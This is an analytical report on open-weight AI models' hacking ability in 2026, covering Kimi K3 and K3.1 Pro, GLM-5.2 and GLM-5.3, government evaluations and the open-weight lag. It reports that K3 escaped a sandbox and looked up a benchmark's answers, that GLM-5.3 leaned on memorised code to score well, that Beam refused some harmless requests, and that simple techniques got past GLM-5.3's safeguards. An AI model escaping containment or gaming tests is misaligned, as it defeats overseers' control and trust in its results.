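Small specialised models do best on short questions with a clear answer. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* cites CyberPal 2.0, a family of IBM Research security models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, which matched or beat much larger models on several benchmarks. The 20-billion-parameter model came first, and the 4-billion-parameter one second, at matching reported flaws to the underlying type of weakness. Defenders need that skill to sort through reports, but it is of little use to someone breaking into a network.

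Spotting a flaw in a function that somebody else has selected is more useful to an attacker, and small general models can often do it without special training. They raise false alarms, but a good scaffold can filter many of these out, and AISLE and Microsoft both found uses for smaller models with this kind of filtering. For high-volume scanning, the largest models' remaining advantage may therefore be too small to justify their price.

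Small models remain far behind the largest ones when they have to decide for themselves what to do next. This work includes choosing where to look in a large program, building an input that reaches the flaw, turning the crash into an exploit and then moving through a network. Security training helped large models with exploits, but no small model came close to them on this kind of work in the published tests. Poor management of long tasks may be one reason. It caused most of the failures of Wallace and colleagues' model, and more practice at security puzzles did little to fix it.

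Attackers can sometimes avoid the hardest part of the search. When a company patches its software, the changed lines show roughly where the flaw was, and the automated attack that Google disclosed in November 2026 started from such patches. An attacker who targets unpatched machines therefore starts with something like the help AISLE gave its models. The attacker still needs a working exploit, and a large model or a skilled person is much harder to replace at that step. For now, a small model is likely to be most useful to attackers as a cheap way to find flaws in an operation run by a larger model or a skilled person.

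## Removing cyber training data from a general model: Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

If security training makes a model better at attacks, a developer could try leaving that training out, and might then be able to publish a general model that writes excellent software but is poor at hacking. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that publishes the weights of its models, tried this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its previous model, Kimi K3, was already much worse at writing exploits than expected from its general test scores.

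### Kimi K3's weak spot

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* places it just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks.

A week later AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with the leading US models and with China's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking.

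| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Complete exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. A model earns credit for each level it reaches, from triggering the faulty code up to running arbitrary code. K3 scored 32.2% without ever reaching the top level.

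K3 did better on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated office network, where it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. K3 never produced a complete exploit on ExploitBench, so the simulation evidently doesn't require exploits that difficult.

Although K3 was weak at exploits, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access and told it to attack. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August K3 also escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

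The comparison with US models has some limits. Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the US models are unnamed. The two institutes tested those models with safeguards turned off. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, and their overall estimate of its cyber ability relies on ExploitBench alone.

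### Did filtered training data cause it?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so uneven. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable by training K3 on its best outputs. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a collection of Fable's answers would contain a lot of programming and general knowledge but very few exploits. A model trained on those answers might match Fable in most subjects and still be bad at hacking.

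The mechanism is plausible, but the hypothesis depends on an unproven allegation. The Decoder argues that the test results support the hypothesis because they showed abilities in the US models that outsiders could hardly have copied. This explains why a copy would lack those abilities, but it isn't evidence that K3 was a copy.

K3's other weaknesses make the hypothesis less convincing. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 was also far behind the best models in mathematics. Filters against hacking requests wouldn't remove mathematics from Fable's answers, so something else must explain that gap, and it might explain the cyber gap too.

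One possible explanation is that K3 was several months behind and its benchmark scores overstated its ability. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator thezvi judged it at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six, and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

A delay of that length would explain the missing exploits. Public models almost never produced complete exploits for V8 until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. A model released in July that was four to six months behind would be about as good as the best models before Mythos Preview, which would also have scored close to zero. Distillation could still have contributed, and thezvi called K3 "somewhat distilled", but K3's results can be explained without it.

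### What Moonshot removed

Developers train large models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Mid-training continues with a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. Reinforcement learning usually comes last.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with far more of this later training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields at once. According to the company's account, summarised by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting flaws as training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

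Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That may be true of Moonshot's intentions, but the model had still practised security tasks. One explanation of Mythos Preview's ability is that it was a byproduct of general training, and the rival explanation is that it came from this kind of practice. Moonshot's account shows how a developer could include such practice in training without setting out to build a hacking model.

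Before the open release, Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. The resulting model, K3.1 Pro, was still very good at programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on command-line work, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot compiled these figures itself, and Maier notes that it took competitors' scores from mixed sources, so small differences mean little. The figures also cover only the released version, so they can't show whether removing the data made K3.1 Pro worse at programming.

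### What the removal cost

Moonshot measured the effect on a private test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It then has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choice, with the software's protections switched on. Constantin reports Moonshot's results for four models, including DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash:

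| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal cost K3.1 Pro

$$90.5 - 81.0 = 9.5$$

percentage points, but the released model was still ahead of K3 by

$$81.0 - 33.3 = 47.7$$

points. Without the removal, the improvement over K3 would have been 57.2 points. Moonshot therefore took away about a sixth of the improvement and left the rest.

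Removing the cyber data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%. The difference in percentage points slightly understates the effect, because a score close to 100% has little room to rise.

UK AISI and CAISI use a scale that deals with this problem. It is based on the odds of success (the number of successes per failure), and every 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in those odds. On this scale, by Moonshot's figures, the removal lowered the score by about 140 points, but the released model still scored about 370 points higher than K3. The removal therefore took away just over a quarter of the improvement over K3.

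Both calculations assume that the scores are precise, but the scores probably aren't. All four match a whole number of tasks solved out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19). That is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of 21.

If the test has 21 tasks, removing the data made a difference of only two tasks. That could easily be luck, and a rough calculation puts the true reduction in the score anywhere between nothing and about 30 points. The improvement over K3 was ten tasks, which is much less likely to be luck. Moonshot's test is therefore good evidence that exploit writing improved greatly even without the security data, but it doesn't reliably show how much difference that data made.

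### Why so much ability remained

Writing exploits relies heavily on ordinary programming skill. A model that practises repairing large programs learns how they handle memory, how to run them in a debugger, and how to keep testing ideas until one works. This training doesn't look like security material, so a filter for such material would leave it in. Moonshot wanted to keep it anyway because it makes K3.1 Pro useful to programmers.

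K3.1 Pro also started from K3, which had already been pretrained. Moonshot removed cyber data only from later training stages, so whatever K3 had learned about security from its pretraining text remained in the model. Filtering that text as well might have had a much larger effect, but it would have been far more expensive because Moonshot would have had to train a new model from scratch.

If K3 was bad at exploits because it had seen too few of them in Fable's answers, as the distillation hypothesis holds, more training without security material shouldn't have helped much. But K3.1 Pro more than doubled K3's score. Unless a lot of security material got past Moonshot's filters, K3's poor results seem to have come more from a lack of general skill and persistence than from a lack of exploit examples.

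### Why one comparison can't settle the matter

Moonshot's comparison is valuable because developers rarely publish results for the same model with and without a particular kind of training data. But Moonshot chose the filter, wrote the test and scored the answers itself, and outsiders would need the unfiltered model to rerun the comparison. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the unfiltered model only as "a similar version", so other differences in training may also have affected the scores.

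The test may also have been too easy. The unfiltered model solved nearly everything, so its advantage on harder exploits could be larger than 9.5 points. The test also covered only one kind of exploit, so it doesn't measure how removing the data affected other skills, such as finding a flaw without a hint.

Moonshot also published no test of whether the effect of removing the data lasts through further training. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, so the 81.0% figure applies to K3.1 Pro as released and may not hold for later versions.

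Maier suggests that other developers, open and closed, could report the same comparison. Several such results on a shared public test would be much more informative than one. The most useful would come from a developer that also filtered its pretraining data, since that approach is most likely to work.

### AISI's test in December

On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results for K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks. AISI compared it with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June to a restricted group of users. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

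| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 attempts completed; average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 completed; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 completed | None completed; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 completed | 0 of 12 completed |

"Doing Life" is a small company network that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software running on every machine. The model starts inside the network, as it does in "The Last Ones". In the advanced version, the model starts outside with no passwords and has to break in through a vulnerable website.

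The single success on the advanced version matters because that version includes getting in from outside, which "The Last Ones" leaves out, and a model that can do this needs less help from a person. But one success in ten is too few to show that K3.1 Pro was better than Mythos 5 at this, and three successes against two is also too small a difference to show which model was better.

Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. An attacker would also have to pay for the failures. If a failed attempt costs about as much as a successful one, each success would cost roughly $140 on "Doing Life", where three attempts in ten succeeded, and roughly $420 on the advanced version, where one in ten did. Both amounts are still much less than a skilled person's wages for several days.

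K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify or trick it. AISI had turned off Mythos 5's safeguards, so although the two models were about equally capable, only K3.1 Pro was available to the public in the form AISI tested.

These results show that a model can carry out a long attack on a network even when its developer has removed security data from its later training. Much of such an attack consists of running tools, reading their output, remembering what has failed and deciding what to try next. Coding agents do the same things, and Moonshot had trained K3.1 Pro to do them well. The results can't show how well the data removal worked, because AISI had no unfiltered version to compare and did not test exploit development, the skill that Moonshot had measured.

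Removing one skill from a general model leaves attackers with its other skills. A model that lacks only exploit writing can still do research, collect passwords and move between machines, and an attacker might use an existing exploit or another tool for the missing stage. Removing a skill would still be worthwhile if few people could do that stage themselves, but K3.1 Pro solved four in five of Moonshot's exploit tasks, so it still had most of its ability to write exploits.

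As in AISI's earlier tests, the networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Both versions of "Doing Life" also had a planted route to the goal. Martin quotes AISI's warning that neither version "necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network". Neither model could complete "Zero Energy", the harder network that GPT-6 Astra had solved.

### Moonshot's case for releasing the model

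Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company judged K3.1 Pro to be still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It argued that hacking ability should spread gradually so that defenders have time to adapt, and that defenders also benefit from open models, which organisations can use to inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

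The argument about defenders has some merit, because an organisation may be unwilling to send its code to an outside company or unable to get approval for a restricted model like Mythos. But the argument is in tension with the data removal, since any resulting loss in K3.1 Pro's ability to find flaws would affect the people maintaining old software as well as attackers.

Moonshot's own test offers some support for the claim about the frontier. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7%, which is slightly above K3.1 Pro but slightly below what K3.1 Pro would have scored without the removal. The release may therefore have added little to the exploit ability that people could already download. But the test had so few tasks that the difference between the two models could be a single exploit.

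The release did advance what open-weight models can do in network attacks. AISI described K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to perform as well as Mythos 5 on its new simulations. This is consistent with Moonshot's statement, because the absolute frontier includes closed models, and OpenAI's were ahead. But the principle rules out little, because the limit on what Moonshot can publish rises whenever a closed developer releases a more capable model, even if defenders have not caught up.

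The principle also treats a closed model's ability as already public once customers can use the model. But the developer can still block requests and ban accounts, so three months of public access give attackers much less than the weights of an equally capable open model would.

Maier objects that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download, and that outsiders can't check Moonshot's comparison with closed models because it used a private test. AISI's results partly address the second objection. They show K3.1 Pro matching Mythos 5, which came out about four and a half months earlier, and this is consistent with Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro was at least three months behind.

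Moonshot may have had other reasons for the removal. A week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls that would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot was about to publish a capable coding model worldwide, so it had good reason to show that it was being careful. The removal would still be real, but this might explain why Moonshot publicised such a modest reduction.

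### A comparison with Beam

Reflection, another AI company, also published an open-weight coding model, Beam, in 2026. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the model has 501.3 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion at a time. The report treats cyberattacks as a severe risk alongside biological and chemical weapons, and Irregular separately evaluated the model's cyber ability.

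Beam's headline safety result measures its willingness to help with harmful requests. Averaged over all kinds of harmful request, it refused or changed the subject 88.9% of the time, the highest rate among the open-weight models in Reflection's main comparison. That average is weak evidence about hacking in particular, but Beam still differs sharply from K3.1 Pro, which refused none of AISI's requests.

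Refusals also have drawbacks. Beam complied with only 81.5% of harmless requests and refused or sidestepped the rest. Security work would probably suffer more than most, since a defender testing a company's network asks for much the same help as a criminal attacking it. Users can also often undo an open-weight model's refusals, which is the main reason to remove the ability instead.

Beam's training also resembled K3.1 Pro's. Over four weeks of reinforcement learning, Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks, including software engineering and command-line work, and its abilities were still rising at the end. Moonshot saw exploit writing improve steadily during this kind of training. If the same happens in other models, a developer that wants a strong open coding model will have to keep checking its hacking ability as training continues, even if it removed cyber data at the start.

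A developer could use both refusal training and data removal. Refusal training would not have stopped a determined attacker who had K3.1 Pro's weights, but it would have made misuse somewhat harder for the many people who use a model without modifying it.

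## How fast the ability spreads: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and the open-weight lag

In December 2026 AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, performed about as well as a closed model four and a half months older. This delay is the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders who can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

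### How hacking ability spreads with a coding model

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. Most people download models like these for programming, but GLM-5.3 is also good at writing exploits. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had also trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. According to KrASIA, however, Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a model for "frontier coding with emergent cyber capabilities", which suggests that the hacking ability was a byproduct.

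A popular coding model also attracts companies that host it cheaply and developers who build scaffolds for it. Attackers benefit from both, and their downloads of the model look no different from those of thousands of programmers.

Fewer people will build on a narrow security tool than on a general model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes Cisco's Antares models, which also have open weights but only look for vulnerabilities in code. Few people outside security have a reason to seek them out. Criminals can still download such a tool, but it doesn't help with the rest of an attack.

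Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the rest of the attack is what matters. He says no single task limits most of the criminal economy, so a private general model that helps with many tasks could change it a great deal. His argument is the opposite of the bottleneck argument for narrow tools. It fits the 2025 espionage campaign fairly well, since Claude spent much of that campaign running existing tools and connecting their results.

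Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, so the developer of an open-weight model has to judge correctly beforehand whether to release them. The tests used to make that decision may underestimate what the model can do once other people have built better scaffolds for it.

### AISI's measurement of July 2026

AISI's first public measurement of the lag covered GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released about two months before GLM-5.2. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of its 70 single-skill tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then looked for closed models with similar success rates and compared release dates.

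At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI found the same matches when it used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each.

AISI ran each model ten times on its cyber ranges, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. Other ranges gave broadly similar results, but AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has so few ranges.

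In its summary, AISI puts both open models four to seven months behind, which fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. V4-Pro's lag on that range must therefore have been more than seven months.

AISI had measured lags of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI warned against assuming the trend would continue, because open-weight models had matched only closed models from February 2026 or earlier and had not yet reproduced the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

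The open-weight models were also cheaper. These are AISI's estimates for one 100-million-token run, with the average progress on "The Last Ones" from AISI's tests and from the later assessment by UK AISI and CAISI:

| Model | Cost of a run | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | Step 16 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | About as far as GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | Step 11 of 32 |
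| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

On average, a run at any of these prices completed only part of an attack. An attacker could make about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help only if some got much further than average and nobody noticed the failures.

Low prices matter more for short jobs that a cheap model can already do. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. In the same comparison between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. All these figures use the developers' advertised prices for their own hosted services. An attacker who wants nobody else to see the requests has to run the model on rented or purchased computers, which may cost more.

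### Why the lag was longer on a whole attack

Small differences in reliability add up over a long attack, just as they do over a long exploit. If one failure ends the attempt, a model that succeeds 95% of the time at each of 32 steps completes the attack about 19% of the time. At 99% a step, it does so about 72% of the time:

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19, \qquad 0.99^{32} \approx 0.72.$$

AISI compared the models by their average number of completed steps. With a chance *p* of success at each step, that average is

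$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^{32} = \frac{p(1-p^{32})}{1-p},$$

which gives about 15 steps at 95% and 27 at 99%. A difference of four percentage points would be easy to miss on 70 short tasks, but on the range it nearly doubles the distance a model covers.

This explains the longer lag only if GLM-5.2 was slightly less reliable than Opus 4.6, because two models that were equally reliable at every step would get equally far, however long the attack. So the range may have revealed a difference that the short tasks were too coarse to detect.

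GLM-5.2, though, seems more likely to have been stopped by a particular obstacle than by random slips. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. AISI's step counts can't show whether it lacked hacking skill or long-term planning.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests that the model may have a planning problem. GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 at hacking but significantly worse on a private programming test, in which a model has to rewrite a whole command-line tool in another programming language. If long jobs are the weakness, ordinary improvements in coding agents could shorten open-weight models' lag on cyber ranges without any more security training.

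### Why the estimates differ

Different evaluators have put the lag at anything from four months to eight:

| Open-weight model | Evaluator | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Single-skill cyber tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | Five fields combined | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Single-skill cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Cyber ranges | nearly 7 |
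| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | about 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several fields combined | about 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | about 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber benchmarks | 6–7 |

The two institutes nearly agree on GLM-5.2's skills on separate security tasks, which both found similar to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI got a longer lag for overall ability because it found GLM-5.2 closest to GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

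CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4-Pro is also about overall ability. It combines nine benchmarks in five fields, according to Hong of Digital Today. It doesn't contradict AISI's estimate of five months for cyber tasks, because a model can be close to the best at hacking and further behind in other subjects.

CAISI also uses a different method. AISI looks for an older closed model with a similar average score. CAISI gives each model *i* an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit all the results if the chance of success is

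$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. This lets CAISI combine benchmarks of very different difficulty, but giving each model only one number hides differences in its ability across kinds of task. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about level with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, but it was well behind the US models on CAISI's exploit and puzzle benchmarks.

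A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after GPT-5.5, but it solved only 39% of CAISI's difficult capture-the-flag puzzles, compared with 70% for GPT-5.5. The best closed models had improved so much in April that being four months behind was a bigger disadvantage than it would have been a year earlier.

That jump also makes the disagreement over GLM-5.3 more important than it looks, because the two estimates differ on whether an open-weight model had caught up with the models that alarmed governments in the spring. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index to estimate a longer lag. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so CAISI's estimate puts it level with models from April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, and Barry's puts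 it level with models from the start of the year.

### The warnings about GLM-5.3

Z.ai gave the first warning on 14 August, when it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. It also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after release.

At the end of September, Anthropic published a stronger warning in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the abilities available to malicious actors, but that defenders could benefit too. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 12% of attempts, close to the 14% for Mythos, according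 to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it stands to benefit from this conclusion. But other evaluators also found weak safeguards in Z.ai's models. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

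Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate, slightly different test, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some scores for finding flaws. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on its memory of that code. A model that remembers the original code can notice what someone has changed, but it has no clean version to compare when the flaw has always been there. Tests of this kind therefore probably overstate how well models find unknown flaws. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the problem doesn't necessarily make the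 lag of open-weight models look shorter than it is.

Epoch AI ran a more realistic experiment on current versions of the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox's security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each new version came out. The model built working attacks against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and each attack could read a file from the computer of anyone who visited a web page. Each attack took no more than 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing to build.

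A newcomer would have to spend more. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, much of it on preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. They spent about the same on Google's Chrome without compromising it. GLM-5.3 also could not compromise the most recent versions of Firefox from the published fixes alone, and needed a second flaw that nobody had made public. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it.

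Before open-weight models could do this work, an attacker needed considerable skill and time or special access to a closed model. No company that hosted GLM-5.3 for Ament and colleagues refused their requests, though they had described the task as a security exercise. Their work is good evidence that an open-weight model could cause harm, but it had no victims.

### The vulnerabilities of October 2026

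By then, people in the software industry were calling the month "Black October". Silcock, a software developer, listed eight security incidents from about a week. The most serious was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of websites. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10.

Silcock (2026) explains in *Is this the new cyber normal?* that two teams of defenders had found the PHP flaws and built exploits for them using closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. A 2024 audit had already found one of the two flaws, but PHP's maintainers had not fixed it, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it. AI's main contribution for that flaw was writing the exploit, which is also the skill in which Mythos Preview had improved most.

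The teams planned to keep the flaws secret until a patch was ready, but details leaked. The PHP Foundation blamed one security company for letting out a video of the exploit and another for publishing fixes six hours early. Attackers were already using the flaws when the official patch came out. The leaks were human mistakes, though AI may have helped attackers turn the leaked details into attacks.

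GitLab, which many organisations use to store and manage code, had two flaws with the maximum severity of 10 in the same month (eSecurity Planet, *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update*, 2026). Someone tried to use one of them against the developers of Alpine Linux, who then rebuilt their server (The Hacker News, *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*, 2026). Neither the flaws nor the attempt has an established link to AI.

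These events, and two attacks from the months on either side, give very different amounts of support to the fear of open-weight models:

| Event | Known role of AI | Known role of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders find and exploit the PHP flaws | Closed models did much of the work | None |
| Attackers use the PHP flaws | Unknown | Unknown |
| GitLab flaws and the attempt on Alpine Linux | None established | None established |
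| Attack on Taiwan's government, reported in August | AI agents automated it | Unclear |
| Automated attack that Google disclosed in November | AI ran every stage of the intrusion | Some of the models ran locally |

It is unclear whether the Taiwanese case involved an open-weight model. Axios reports that researchers at the company Dream attributed the attack to "open-source AI agents", but an agent's scaffold can be open-source while the model inside it is closed. The attack that Google disclosed is better evidence of open-weight use because the attackers ran a model locally, which normally requires its weights, though they also used frontier models.

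So the October wave is evidence that AI speeds up finding and exploiting flaws, but it is weak evidence about open weights. If GLM-5.3 had never come out, the two teams would still have found the PHP flaws with closed models, and the details could still have leaked.

### Lambert's second thoughts, and a forecast for 2027

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached about the same level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public sign of change. He expected more incidents, but saw them as an acceleration rather than a sudden leap in risk.

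After the October vulnerabilities, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software, and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting disaster. But he still thought an exploit was only one step towards doing harm. To use the Firefox attack, for example, a criminal would also have to get people to visit the web page.

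Lambert is right that the worst predictions had not come true by the end of October. Widespread failures of public infrastructure would have been hard to miss, so their absence is good evidence against a sudden catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence against a steady rise in ordinary crime, because two months is a short time for criminals to build new operations around a model, and quieter uses of downloaded weights leave few traces.

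In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast a steady rise in intrusions. It thought AI was highly likely to increase their volume and impact up to 2027 by improving existing techniques, without creating new kinds of attack. It expected most groups to adapt commercial and open-source models, and thought capable open-source releases would probably make this easier. The events of 2026 mostly fit this forecast.

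The centre also expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term. That now looks too cautious, because criminals and lone hacktivists ran largely automated attacks in 2026. Its prediction about speed has held up better. When it announced the forecast, NCSC warned that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Epoch AI's fastest attack on Firefox took 12 hours.

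### The case for open weights in defence

The best example on the defenders' side comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When it was investigating a breach of its own systems that involved OpenAI's models, safeguards stopped leading US models from helping, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Investigating a break-in means studying malicious code and retracing the attack, and a cautious closed model may refuse to do either. An organisation may not have time to apply for special access during an emergency.

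Open weights also let an organisation keep its code private and adapt the model to its own systems, and no provider can change or withdraw that model. AISI relies on access to weights for some of its safety research.

Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced tools, Baptista and Chen reported in August. It offered to scan open-source projects with a GLM model and said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. These are Z.ai's own figures, but finding and reporting flaws in widely used software helps everyone who runs it.

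Closed models can provide some of the same benefits. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software while the company restricted access to Mythos Preview, according to Fasano and colleagues. The strongest argument for open weights is therefore that they reach people such programmes leave out. A volunteer maintaining a small library may never get an invitation, and a foreign government may not want to depend on an American company. But those who benefit most from open weights also include attackers whom a closed developer would ban.

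Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks defence has the advantage because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. The disagreement is partly about how fast defenders can act on what a model finds. An attacker can use a new exploit immediately, while a defender has to write a patch, test it and install it on every machine.

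Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side gains more overall, but recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now both issue weekly updates. Delangue's argument is most convincing for software like these browsers, which one company can repair for hundreds of millions of people at once. It is least convincing for an old hospital system that nobody has updated in years, because a flaw a defender finds with an open model may stay unfixed long after an attacker has found it too.

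## Do general models make people better attackers? RAND's human experiment

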